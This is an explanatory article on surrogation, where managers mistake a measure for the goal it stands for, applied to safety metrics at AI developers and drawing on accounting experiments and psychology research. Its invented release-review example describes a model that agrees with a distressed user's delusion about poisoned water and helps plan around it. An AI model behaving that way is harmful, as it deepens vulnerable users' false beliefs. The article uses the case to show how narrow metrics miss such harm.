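# When safety metrics replace the safety they measure inside AI organizations

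## What does it mean for a safety metric to replace safety?

Surrogation is the tendency of managers to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Accounting researchers named it in 2012 and have studied it since, often in experiments where people make business decisions. A safety metric replaces safety when the people responsible for a product's safety do this. They set out to make the product safe, choose a number to track their progress, and come to think of that number as safety itself. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) track safety with such numbers, so they are an obvious place to look for surrogation.

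A developer is an organization that builds or trains an AI model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own products or decisions, such as a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers. A responsible-AI dashboard displays measures of fairness, safety, privacy or compliance to the people who make decisions about a system. A safety KPI (key performance indicator) is a safety number that an organization reports regularly and uses to judge teams, products or managers. At a release review, someone decides whether a model or feature may go to users.

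Suppose a developer must choose between two models. Its staff give both the same 2,000 test prompts. Model A gives 4 harmful replies and model B gives 10, so the dashboard shows a harmful-reply rate of 0.2% for A and 0.5% for B. Expert testers also have long, open-ended conversations with each model. They report that A encourages distressed users in false beliefs. When a tester plays someone who is sure that the neighbours are poisoning the water, A agrees and helps them plan around it. None of the 2,000 prompts covers conversations like that, and the team picks A at the release review.

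### Constructs and measures

Safety, in this example, is a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly. Harrison (2025), in *Construct Rules*, describes constructs as abstractions that researchers stipulate about the properties of whatever they study. Customer satisfaction, trust and loyalty are also constructs. *Constructs vs. Variables*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, contrasts such constructs with temperature, which people can read off a thermometer. To track a construct, people record a measure, or metric, which is a number that represents it. Examples include a seven-point satisfaction rating and the share of test prompts that draw a harmful reply.

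A measure rarely matches its construct completely. A measurement gap is a part of the construct that no measure in use covers. Harm that builds up over a long conversation with a distressed person is a safety problem in any ordinary sense of the word, but the invented developer does not measure it. Customer surveys have gaps too. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) presents research on the distance between what surveys measure and what matters to customers, and the researchers even asked whether some businesses would do better not to survey customers at all.

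Most organizations could not follow that advice in every case. Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that once a system is too large for a manager to keep all of it in mind, somebody has to take measurements and write reports. Managing by a general sense of how things are going gets harder as the system grows. For example, an executive who signs off on a dozen models a year cannot read the transcripts for each.

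A second reason is that people have to account to others for their work. Yuji Ijiri, who taught accounting and economics at Carnegie Mellon University, recalled in *World of I, you and it* (1976) that when he told his ten-year-old daughter he taught accounting, she answered that she already knew counting. He decided that accounting differs from counting because it is done to someone else, while people count alone. A department head accounts to a division manager, who accounts to headquarters, and whoever receives the account has a right to know how far the other has met the goal. Glover, in *Yuji Ijiri*, places this relationship at the core of Ijiri's research. Ijiri thought that society needs a simple indicator of performance to motivate people, even where it is absurd to reduce a huge amount of activity to one figure, such as earnings per share.

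The release team is in this position because it has to justify its choice to people who never saw the tests. It is much easier to pass "0.2% against 0.5%" up a hierarchy than a folder of conversations.

### From "surrogates" to surrogation

The word "surrogate" also goes back to Ijiri. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) quotes his 1975 book on accounting measurement, in which he wrote that the figures a measurement produces have no use apart from representing the state of other things. He gave the name "surrogate" to anything that people use to convey information about something else. Every measure is a surrogate in this sense, and there is nothing wrong with that.

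Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, made the noun into the name of a mistake. Ideally, they wrote, managers see measures as "imperfect proxies" for constructs. Surrogation is what happens when managers fail to appreciate this and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". A year later, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, put the emphasis a little differently: managers "lose sight of the strategic construct(s)" behind the measures, and subsequently act as though the measures were the constructs. (A strategic construct is whatever the firm's strategy aims at, such as quality or satisfied customers.)

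Their example is a firm that wants to serve its customers well and uses a survey score to measure customer satisfaction. The score captures satisfaction imperfectly, so a manager who treats the score as satisfaction itself will make decisions that are flawed to the extent that the score is. One can imagine the manager spending the whole service budget on what the survey asks about and no longer wondering whether customers care about anything else. In the same way, the release team has surrogated if it has come to treat "safer" as meaning "lower harmful-reply rate", and so considers the question of which model is safer settled once it has the rates.

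Both definitions combine a state of mind (losing sight) with conduct (acting as though). The idea is hard to apply mainly because an outsider sees only the conduct, and people who haven't lost sight of anything can still act as though a score were the goal for other reasons.

### Why did the team release model A?

Suppose that the team read the testers' report, believed it, and released A anyway because the team's bonus depends on the harmful-reply rate. This is gaming, which means improving a measure for reward while knowing that the construct does not improve. The usual example is a story from colonial India. As Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) tell it in *Goodhart's Law*, British officials offered a bounty on cobra skins, and some citizens began to breed cobras. The story is an example of gaming because the breeders know that they are not reducing the number of cobras. Manheim and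 Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat the episode as only supposedly historical.

Suppose instead that the team read the same report but never saw it as information about safety. They say that A is the safer model, and they mean it, because A is at 0.2%. Somebody files the testers' finding under "tone". This is surrogation, and nobody is cheating. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes work by the accounting researchers Cheng, Chang and Wang, who stress that managers who surrogate are not deliberately ignoring the strategy and that "good people sometimes do the wrong thing". They give the example of a mining company that gets a high sustainability rating from an agency. Its managers believe that their sustainability strategy has worked, although it has done no lasting good for the communities around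 the mines.

Or perhaps the report never reached the team. The testers worked in another department and filed their findings a week after the review. The team knew that 2,000 prompts are a small sample of what users will do, and it would have chosen B if it had seen the findings. The measurement gap exists in every version of the story, because the prompts never cover those conversations, but in this version the gap is enough to explain the release without greed or confusion.

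The team may also have made none of these mistakes. It may have read the report, compared the harm to distressed users with what B did in its 10 bad replies (which might include usable instructions for making a poison), and judged A less dangerous. Others could disagree, but the team would still have been making a judgment about safety. Choosing the model with the better score therefore does not show that the team confused the score with safety.

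To help tell these cases apart, we can ask whether the team had the report and whether it would have chosen differently without the bonus. If it had no report, the gap explains the choice. If it had the report and would have switched to B without the bonus, it was gaming. If it had the report and would have picked A anyway, we also need to know how it weighed the testers' findings. A team that can't remember weighing them at all has probably surrogated. It is hard to say honestly whether a bonus changed a decision, even one's own. Motives also mix, and a team that starts out chasing a bonus may come to believe in the number.

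Published work sometimes confuses surrogation with gaming. Akinyele illustrates surrogation with university teachers who raise students' grades late in the semester to get better evaluations. But as he describes them, these teachers act on the knowledge that their own assessment depends on what students think. He doesn't describe them as believing that they now teach better, so the example looks like gaming. Operational distortion, which means changing real decisions to improve a measure without improving what it stands for, is also classified inconsistently. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* classes it as a form of gaming. Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, reserves "surrogation" for the belief that a measure reflects reality more than it does, and treats the distorted decisions separately. Bentley's usage seems better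 because it lets researchers check whether the belief is present.

These distinctions matter because the problems need different remedies. A gaming team already has the facts, so more briefings about distressed users would not help. The developer would have to change what the bonus depends on, or give the decision to people with no stake in the rate. A surrogating team would still release A at the review if its bonus were removed, because it thinks A is safer. That team needs something that makes it notice the difference between the rate and safety. Cheng, Chang and Wang suggest inviting managers to consider whether their measures are still appropriate. A team that never saw the report needs to receive it before the review, and then needs a set of prompts about distressed users.

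Most engineers would probably think first of adding prompts, which closes this gap but helps less with the other problems. A gaming team would tune its next model to the new prompts. A surrogating team would mistake the longer list for safety, as it did the shorter one, and would be no better prepared for the next hazard outside the list.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The trouble with targets is widely known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Davies complains loses the point. Goodhart was thinking of the British money supply, which had a fairly stable relation to prices and economic activity until the authorities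 tried to steer them by targeting it. Campbell's law, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is similar. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it should monitor.

These are claims about what happens to a measure, and to the activity around it, when people lean on it. Surrogation is a claim about what people believe. Manheim and Garrabrant make the contrast easy to see, because they define a Goodhart effect in purely statistical terms, as a collapse of the relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization. They sort such effects into four types:

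- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- *Adversarial*: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy.

The regressional type can occur even when nobody manipulates the measure or is deceived. If a measure M equals the goal G plus noise that averages out to zero, the option with the highest M tends to have both a high G and favorable noise, so its G is on average lower than its M. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. The invented developer faces it too. If a coin toss had decided which model gave each of the 14 harmful replies, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 10 would still occur about 18% of the time, so some of A's lead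 may be luck. Even if a statistician on the team pointed this out, the model with the lowest rate would still be, on average, less safe than its rate suggests.

Surrogation can also occur without a Goodhart effect. Suppose nobody has tuned either model to the 2,000 prompts, and the rate predicts harmful replies to everyday questions as well as it ever did. The team may still mistake the rate for safety and disregard the testers' report.

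The mistake does more harm when the measure doesn't closely track what it is supposed to measure. The NC State ERM Initiative, a university program on risk management, warns that surrogation is most destructive where metric and strategy are badly aligned. Davies gives the example of smallpox eradication, where the number of infections is a very good measure of success. A health official who thought only about that number would not go far wrong. The share of prompts that draw a harmful reply tracks safety much less closely.

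The last difference is that surrogation may not need a reward. Stumborg and colleagues explain Goodhart's law through incentives: an organization rewards performance on a measure, which gives people a reason to manipulate it. Choi and colleagues explain surrogation by attribute substitution, in which a person answers a hard question by unknowingly answering an easier one, and people can do that whether or not they are rewarded. Roland Berger's *Making your numbers*, an article about Tayler's research, mentions later studies in which people focused on a number once they understood that someone was collecting it, even though no incentive was attached to it. If that holds outside the laboratory, the invented developer could abolish the bonus and keep the harmful-reply rate on the dashboard for information only, and its reviewers might still treat 0.2% as the answer to whether model A is safe.

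## What happens in experiments when managers are given a measure?

It is hard to tell whether a manager in a company would have chosen differently without a bonus. This is much easier in an experiment, where the researcher gives everybody the same facts about an invented firm and randomly chooses who gets the bonus. If the two groups then choose differently on average, the bonus is probably the reason, because random assignment spreads greedy and careless people about evenly across both groups.

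To study surrogation, the researcher also needs a choice in which the measure favours one option and the strategy favours another. For example, a hotel chain might want satisfied guests and track satisfaction with a survey at check-out. A manager can spend the year's budget on a friendlier front desk, which would raise the survey score by 10 points, or on quieter rooms, which would raise it by 6. The desk has a disproportionate effect on the score because guests fill in the survey a minute after talking to the staff there, but a good night's sleep matters more to most of them. A manager who keeps satisfaction in mind would pick the rooms. If a manager picked the desk because they had come to treat the score as satisfaction itself, a researcher would count that as surrogation.

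But a manager whose bonus depends on the score has a reason to pick the desk even without mistaking the score for what it measures. The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether the manager is surrogating or gaming.

### Pay on one measure and pay on several

Choi and colleagues ran two experiments for the 2012 paper that named surrogation. They compared pay based on a single measure of a strategic construct with pay based on several measures of it. The results supported their prediction that the single measure would lead to more surrogation.

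Their reasoning came from attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. This requires an easier question to be available, and tying pay to a single measure provides one. If the hotel manager's pay depends on the survey score, repeat bookings and complaints, no single number can so easily replace satisfaction in the manager's mind. The manager also has to think about how the three measures fit together, which is a reminder that each is incomplete.

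Financial incentives alone could also explain the switch. Suppose the friendlier desk raises the survey score by 10 points and repeat bookings by 1 point, while the quieter rooms raise both by 6. A bonus of $100 per survey point pays $1,000 for the desk and $600 for the rooms. A bonus of $50 per point on each measure pays $550 for the desk and $600 for the rooms. A manager who cares only about money would switch to the rooms, and the hotel would get the better decision even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

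Choi and colleagues could test this explanation because they also varied the pay in other ways. They removed the incentive, and they changed it so that maximizing the measure had an opportunity cost, meaning that the chooser gave up money by doing it. In the hotel example, the two kinds of manager should then behave differently:

| Pay scheme | Manager who is after the bonus | Manager who takes the score for satisfaction |
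|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a high score | Desk | Desk |
| No bonus | No reason to prefer the desk | Desk |
| Choosing the desk costs the manager money | Rooms | Desk, unless the cost is too high |

The tendency to favour the measure persisted in both variations. This is the best evidence in the 2012 work that surrogation differs from gaming, since a person who only wants money has no reason to keep maximizing a number that no longer earns them any, let alone one that costs them money.

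The results also suggest that some surrogation occurs without an incentive, that paying managers on a single measure increases it, and that spreading the pay over several measures reduces the increase. A firm that pays on several measures may therefore still have about as much surrogation as it would with no incentive.

Not everyone who stuck with the measure was necessarily making a mistake, because an employer who bases bonuses on a survey score is also telling managers that the score matters. They might reasonably suppose that head office has studied the question and found the score to be the best available guide to satisfaction, and still believe this after the bonus ends. To rule this out, a researcher needs participants who have no reason to think the measure has any special standing.

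### A measure with no pay attached

Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022) found in *Surrogation fundamentals* that managers can surrogate on a measure, treating it as the goal it represents, merely because someone has given it to them, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. They did so even when told that the measure was no more and no less important to their pay than other measures. Managers who believed this had little reason to think that head office considered the measure special.

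An earlier paper from the same project, *Surrogation* (2018), starts from the idea that measures are meant to give people something more concrete than an abstract strategic objective. That concreteness makes a measure useful, but it also creates the risk of surrogation. A manager wants a score of 84 because it is definite and "satisfied guests" is vague, but this also makes the score easy to mistake for guests' satisfaction.

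The result is more open to dispute than the one about pay, because relying on a measure isn't always wrong. A hotel manager who has survey scores but can only guess how well guests sleep should give the scores some weight. The mistake is giving them more weight than they deserve, considering what they leave out. A researcher can identify that mistake only if the facts of the case make the option that maximizes the measure clearly worse and the participants understood those facts.

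Participants may also assume that a researcher mentions things for a reason. If the instructions single out a survey score, some people will guess that they should use it, and telling them that it matters no more than other measures may not fully cancel the hint. People in companies also notice which numbers the boss presents first. But a manager who follows such a hint may still have the strategy in mind.

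In a field experiment at a large retail chain, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang's *Information, Incentives, and Attention* varied whether store managers received information on a profit metric and whether they received performance pay based on it. Each raised profits significantly. The experiment did not find that the two reinforced each other, although standard economic theory suggests they should, since information shows a manager how to earn the bonus and the bonus gives a reason to use the information. The evidence fits the idea that both practices work by directing attention.

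Being shown a number can change what real store managers do, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. In this experiment, the stores did better as a result. A retailer wants profit, and a profit metric is close to that goal, so managers could concentrate on the metric without neglecting much. The experiment didn't test whether managers confuse a number with a goal it represents badly.

### Eighty people and a water plant

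In Akinyele's 2019 experiment, 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, each played the general manager of a water treatment plant in the fictional Sparky City. A consultant had proposed nine alternatives to the plant's current chemicals to save money. For each one, participants saw the savings and the effect on the number of microorganisms in the water. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range but might still lower its quality. Participants read that poorer water can seriously affect people who are very old, very young or in bad health.

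Akinyele varied the pay and the description of the city council. Half the participants received a fixed 100,000 "lira", an experimental currency, worth $5 in total. The others received 20% of the savings they chose, or $1 for every 100,000 lira they saved the plant. This was a significant amount compared with the basic fee of $2.50.

The experiment used the description of the council to represent organizational culture. Half the participants read that the council was controlling and rigid and wanted the greatest savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, as long as the water stayed within the acceptable range. The other half read that the council was flexible and wanted savings but would also consider the warnings.

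Akinyele scored surrogation by the number of the alternative that a participant chose, from 1 to 9, with higher numbers counting as more surrogation. These were the averages:

| | Controlling council | Flexible council | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.85 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Share of the savings | 7.20 | 6.76 | 6.98 |

Performance pay moved the average choice by 2.4 places on the list. If pay made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments. With only 80 people, the size of the effect is less certain than its existence, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.5 places. Pay accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in what people chose.

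Culture made no detectable difference. The averages were 6.03 with the controlling council and 5.58 with the flexible one, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. Akinyele had also predicted that a flexible council would reduce surrogation more under fixed pay than under performance pay, so pay would have a larger effect with the flexible council. The results did not support this, as performance pay raised the average by 2.35 places with the controlling council and 2.50 with the flexible one, a negligible difference.

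This is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter. The same data are compatible with a cultural effect of about one and a half places, which would be more than half the size of the pay effect. Akinyele suggests that participants may not have internalized the culture, or that the money outweighed it. They did notice the description, because they rated the controlling council 6.35 on average for being controlling and rigid, and the flexible one 2.58. Their ratings differed much less on the question closest to surrogation, which was whether the council considered only quantifiable metrics. There the controlling council got 5.70 and the flexible one 4.65. Participants also read only a few lines about a city council, which is a poor substitute for years of working somewhere.

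### What does a choice reveal about a belief?

Three of Akinyele's participants could have chosen alternative 8 for different reasons. One might have reasoned that all nine alternatives were within the acceptable range, so the water was safe and only the savings were left to consider. Another might have thought that a few frail people could fall ill, but wanted the extra dollars anyway. A third might have had the same concern but trusted that whoever set the acceptable range had allowed for frail people.

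All three participants get a score of 8. The first has surrogated, by treating a limit on microorganisms as if it were safety itself. The second is gaming the measure, and the third has made a judgment about safety that may or may not be right.

Akinyele's theory does not require the score to separate the first two. He allows that managers may surrogate "consciously or subconsciously", and his conscious surrogators are people who see no reason to look past the numbers that determine their pay. This is reasonable for predicting decisions but less helpful for finding out whether people have lost sight of the goal, because an ordinary response to money would produce the same result. Akinyele cites an earlier field experiment in which workers produced about 20% more on piece rates than on a fixed wage, which can be explained without supposing that the workers were confused.

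The water plant experiment is also an imperfect parallel to the hotel example, where the manager's pay depends on a number that stands for what the hotel wants. In Sparky City, pay depended on savings, which were a rival goal to safe water and not a measure of it. The count of microorganisms did represent safety, but nobody's pay depended on it. Participants with the controlling council had also read that the council wanted maximum savings within the acceptable range, so those who chose accordingly were arguably doing their job.

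The scoring also lacks a correct answer. Participants with fixed pay chose 4.56 on average, close to the middle of the list. Nobody knows which alternative a clear-headed manager would have picked, so we can't tell whether these participants surrogated a little or not at all. The experiment can show that one group chose alternatives further down the list than another, but not how many people in either group made a mistake.

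Akinyele's result is therefore good evidence that pay tied to a number changes decisions, but only indirect evidence about beliefs. The 2012 experiments give better evidence about beliefs because Choi and colleagues checked whether the preference for the measure outlasted the reward. Even so, they had to infer the belief from the choice. A more direct method would have been to ask participants in the water experiment, after they chose, to rate how safe the water would be under each alternative. Someone who was gaming the measure would probably have rated alternative 8 below alternative 4, while someone who equated the acceptable range with safety would have rated them about the same.

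In his 2019 experiments on narrative reporting, Bentley examined people's decisions separately from their beliefs about the causal link between the measure they were paid on and the outcome. Incentive pay affected both. A study like Akinyele's does not examine those beliefs.

### Would the results hold up?

Akinyele's participants were Mechanical Turk workers, not managers. Most (84%) had more than five years of work experience, but probably few had run anything like a water plant. *Students as surrogates for managers* (Trottier and Gordon, 2018) compared students with managers in a replicated experiment. The two groups gave significantly different answers, but both led to the same conclusion. If that is typical, Akinyele's finding that pay increases the score is more likely to carry over to managers than the figure of 2.4 places. However, this was a single experiment on another subject,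 and managers may differ in ways that matter more here, such as having long worked with targets.

The quality of online answers is a separate worry. *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, by Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues, reports giving the same survey to Mechanical Turk workers several times and finding that the share of unusable data rose from a little over 2% in 2013 to almost 90% in 2022. Akinyele submitted his paper in October 2018, well before the last of those surveys, and his participants had to answer a question about their pay scheme correctly before they could continue. Careless answers also probably don't explain the pay effect, because people who click at random average about 5 on a list of nine under either pay scheme, which would shrink the gap between the groups. They could, however, have helped to hide an effect of culture.

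Replication is a bigger problem. Akinyele writes that his results corroborate those from 2012, and broadly they do, but he used a different task and made a different comparison, between performance pay and fixed pay. He did not test pay based on several measures, so his experiment provides no further evidence that using several measures reduces surrogation, the finding a company would most like to rely on.

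The research also comes from a small group of people. Tayler's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the 2012 and 2013 papers, the 2022 paper on measurement without pay, and a brain-imaging study from 2024. It also lists *On Surrogation and Operating Distortion*, a working paper with Bentley and others that was still unpublished in February 2026. Several papers by overlapping authors are weaker evidence than the same number from independent researchers, because people who share tasks and scoring habits can also miss the same problems. The overlap is not improper, since people who discover an effect usually go on studying it.

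Some of the newer work comes from elsewhere. Cheng, Chang and Wang, researchers at two Australian universities, conducted the study of flexible performance measures that UNSW BusinessThink describes. Experiments like theirs also give indirect support to the basic effect, as does the 2013 experiment in which Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when managers helped select the strategy. If surrogation were only noise in the scoring, it would be surprising for it to fall under the conditions the theory predicts.

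The brain-imaging study *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that people who took longer to respond surrogated less, meaning they were less prone to treat the measure as the objective itself. Its data files are public, so outsiders can check the analysis.

Researchers disagree more about what causes surrogation than about whether it happens. Instead of attribute substitution, Akinyele proposes inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In Bentley's account, people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. A direct challenge to the finding would be useful, such as a large experiment that repeated the 2012 tasks exactly, with working managers and scoring rules fixed in advance.

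For now, the evidence is strongest for pay based on a single measure. Using different tasks, Choi and colleagues, Bentley, and Akinyele all found that it shifts decisions, beliefs, or both toward the measure. In the 2012 paper, the preference persisted when the money was gone, which any explanation other than surrogation has to account for. The evidence that using several measures weakens the effect is narrower and comes mainly from the same paper.

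The claim that measurement alone is enough is based mostly on the work of Black and colleagues, with some support from the 2012 conditions without incentives. The claim is plausible, and the retail experiment shows that managers respond to a number even when it doesn't affect their pay. But one more good experiment by an independent team could raise or lower the confidence the claim deserves.

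## Why does the measure take the goal's place in people's minds?

Researchers offer two main explanations for surrogation. The first is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question about the measure instead of a hard one about the goal, without noticing the swap. This can happen without a reward or a boss. In the second, people start by favouring the measure to please whoever evaluates them, and later come to believe in it because the belief makes sense of what they have been doing. This explanation requires a period in which people act against their own judgment, so it describes how gaming could turn into surrogation.

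### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed attribute substitution as a general account of intuitive judgment. Someone who sets out to judge one attribute, the target attribute, instead judges a related one that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), gives the example of a person who has to estimate how many long-distance relationships break up within a year and may answer according to how easily they can remember such breakups.

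An experiment with an invented graduate student, Tom W., shows how complete the switch can be. Participants read that Tom was orderly and competent, wrote dull prose and had little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, because the psychology students had judged resemblance instead of likelihood. They should have relied mainly on the size of each field, since they knew that the description came from old personality tests of doubtful validity. Tom tended to resemble students in the smaller fields, so a ranking based on size would have run in roughly the opposite direction.

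A measure replaces a goal in this way only when the goal is hard to call to mind, the measure is easy to call to mind, and the person does not reject the swap.

A safety goal easily meets the first condition. To answer "How safe is this model?", a reviewer would have to imagine what a very large number of users might type, what the model would reply, and what some of those users would then do. Much of the harm hasn't happened yet. The reviewer can't judge the model's safety at a glance, as one can judge a tower's height.

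A safety score meets the second condition just as easily. The answer to "What is the harmful-reply rate?" is on the slide: 0.2%. Chang et al. (2024), in *Does Counting Change What Counts*, found that people compare numeric information more fluently than other kinds, and that this helps explain why numbers sway their trade-offs, including in hiring and charitable giving. Even someone who has read two folders of conversations will find them much harder to compare than two percentages.

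A number may also take the goal's place because people have just seen it. Kahneman describes a survey that asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the last month. When the happiness question came first, the answers had almost no correlation. When the dating question came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, apparently because students were still thinking about their love lives when they judged their lives as a whole. A release review follows the same order when reviewers see the harmful-reply rate before judging whether the model is safe.

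People check their intuitive answers only lightly, so the third condition can be met even though most people who work with a score know that it is imperfect. Shane Frederick asked students how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but half of the 93 students at Princeton and 56% of the 293 at the University of Michigan gave the intuitive answer of 10 cents, which a few seconds of arithmetic would have corrected.

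Kahneman says that people who substitute one attribute for another understand the question they were asked but "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". A reviewer can therefore sincerely agree that the harmful-reply rate is not the same thing as safety, and ten minutes later judge safety by that rate alone. Statistical training helps when a problem makes the relevant rule obvious, but otherwise trained people make much the same mistakes as others. Time pressure, a second task and even a good mood make it harder for people to correct themselves, and a review just before a launch could involve all three.

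A more innocent explanation of such cases is that people understood the question differently. If someone asks how likely a basketball team is to win, it is reasonable to answer by comparing the strength of the two teams. Kahneman doubts that this explains the Tom W. result, because educated people don't think "probable" means "similar". The explanation is more plausible in a company. If colleagues routinely use "safe" to mean "below the 1% threshold", a reviewer who answers with the rate may be using the word as they do. Users are no better off, but the mistake then lies in the company's vocabulary, and a more attentive reviewer might not correct it.

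### What does the brain-imaging study add?

If attribute substitution explains surrogation, people should find measures easier to grasp than strategies. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (*Management Science*, 2024), Paul Black, William Tayler and three co-authors looked for signs of this in the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen levels, which rise where nerve cells are more active.

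The researchers recorded participants' brain activity as they processed phrases that named measures and phrases that named strategic objectives. "Survey score" would be a measure phrase and "customer satisfaction" a strategy phrase. They compared the difference in activity with the better-known difference between concrete words such as "hammer" and abstract words such as "justice". Regions that are more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for measures than for strategies, and regions that are less active for concrete words were less active for measures. In this respect, participants processed measures more like concrete words and strategies more like abstract ones.

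The study also found that greater brain activity and longer response times both went with less surrogation. The researchers take this as evidence that people can reduce surrogation by thinking harder. This fits the third condition, because rejecting a swap takes effort and time.

The two findings support different parts of the explanation, and neither directly shows people substituting a measure for its goal. The first two conditions require the resemblance found between measures and concrete words. But a manager who is gaming a survey score presumably finds "survey score" just as concrete as one who has mistaken it for satisfaction. Similar activity in a brain region doesn't prove that people are having similar thoughts either, since most regions are involved in many kinds of task.

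The link with response times is a correlation. Slowing down may help people keep the strategy in mind. Alternatively, people who care more about the strategy, or understand it better, may take longer and be less likely to replace it with the measure. In that case, forcing a hasty manager to wait 30 seconds would achieve little. An experiment that randomly assigned people to decide quickly or slowly could distinguish these explanations. The research on time pressure that Kahneman cites makes the first one plausible, but it is about other kinds of judgment.

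*Ten Challenges for Decision Neuroscience* argues that a typical study in the field has people make choices in a simplified task and identifies neural correlates of those choices, which leaves important aspects of the mechanism open. Spending a few seconds with a phrase in a scanner is also very different from arguing for weeks as a team about a release decision. The imaging study makes attribute substitution somewhat more credible as an explanation of surrogation, but the experiments on choices remain the main evidence.

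### Believing in what one has been doing

Attribute substitution can happen the first time someone sees a measure. The second explanation, cognitive dissonance, concerns people who have worked under one for a while. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. They can relieve it by changing either, but since they can't change past actions, they often change their beliefs.

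Strategic Finance describes an IT help desk that judged its technicians by the number of tickets they closed per shift. Technicians began to pick the easy tickets, and harder problems sometimes waited for weeks. This is operational distortion. (Had they recorded tickets that never existed, it would have been reporting distortion, which falsifies the data and leaves the work alone.)

A help desk technician who has avoided hard tickets for six months may still think of herself as good at helping people. She knows that a colleague in accounts has been without a working printer since March. She could start taking hard tickets again, but she would close fewer. It is easier to decide that a good help desk is one that closes a lot of tickets, because her record looks excellent by that standard.

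Something has to start the distortion. *Using the Science of Reporting to Improve the Reporting of Science* (Bloomfield, 2017) uses the term "measure management" for working on the measure instead of the construct. It lists the contributing factors as error in the measure, the strength of the incentive, transparency, and people's discretion over both their work and their reports. Transparency presumably matters because people can only manage a measure if they know how it works. The help desk had all of these to some degree, as do many engineering teams with a published target.

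Believing in the measure also makes distorting it easier to excuse. *Drivers of Public Opinion on the Acceptability of Distorting Performance Measures* (Bentley, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which the public judged such distortion largely by how harmful it seemed and how far it violated norms. If people judge themselves the same way, a technician who thinks closed tickets are what users need has little reason to feel guilty about distorting the ticket count.

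### Chess players with a boss

Bentley tested this account in 2019 with experienced chess players. Chess suits the test because it has a crude measure of who is winning and a much better one. The crude measure is material count, which adds up the value of each side's remaining pieces (usually 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 5 for a rook) and ignores where they stand. The better measure is the engine score, a computer evaluation of both material and position. Players know that a side with equal material can have a winning attack.

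Two of the boards show how Bentley used this:

| | Engine score | Material count |
|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | 4.34 | 4 |
| Strategic advantage | 4.36 | 0 |

One side is winning by almost the same margin on both boards. On the first, the lead is visible from a count of the pieces. On the second, the piece count is level and the advantage is entirely positional. An experienced player should bet about the same amount on each, so a larger bet on the first board indicates a bias toward the crude measure, the piece count. Bentley calculated each group's bias as its average bet on boards of the first kind minus its average bet on the second.

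In each of three phases, players acting as employees studied 10 boards along with the material counts, bet on white or black, and explained each bet in a few sentences. In the first phase they bet for themselves. In the second they bet on behalf of a boss, another participant, who compared four employees at a time and divided a bonus among them. In the third they bet for themselves again, with no boss.

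The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but never the boards, the engine scores or the results of the games. A large bet on a board with a material count of 0 would therefore look reckless to the boss. All the employees wrote explanations. Half knew that the boss would read them and half knew that the boss would not, which was the only difference between the groups.

When the boss arrived, employees whose explanations went unread shifted their bets toward boards with a material advantage, which is operational distortion. Employees whose explanations reached the boss went on betting much as before. The boss couldn't check the explanations, so an employee could have invented a brilliant attack to justify a foolish bet. Even so, the chance to explain removed most of the pressure to bet by the piece count.

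The third phase tested what the players believed. With no boss to impress, every player had a financial reason to return to the bets most likely to win. The players whose explanations had gone unread did not fully return to them, and still favoured material over position. As an invented example, if their bias was 1 point in the first phase, 4 in the second and 2.5 in the third, the 3-point rise would be distortion for the boss's benefit. The 1.5 points that remained in the third phase would be surrogation, and would cost the players their own money.

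Players who had explained themselves to the boss were also more likely to write about unmeasured aspects of the game when they later bet for themselves. What they wrote is closer to direct evidence of what they had in mind than their bets are.

### Does dissonance explain the chess result?

Fatigue probably does not explain the difference. Tired players might fall back on counting pieces by the third phase, but fatigue should have affected both groups. The mere presence of the material count cannot explain the difference either, because players saw it in all three phases. Any substitution it caused from the start is already part of the first-phase bias.

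Habit is harder to rule out, because players who had spent 10 boards betting by material may have kept doing so without believing anything new about chess. Attribute substitution could also explain the result if the second phase left players thinking about material count, as the question about dates left the students thinking about dates.

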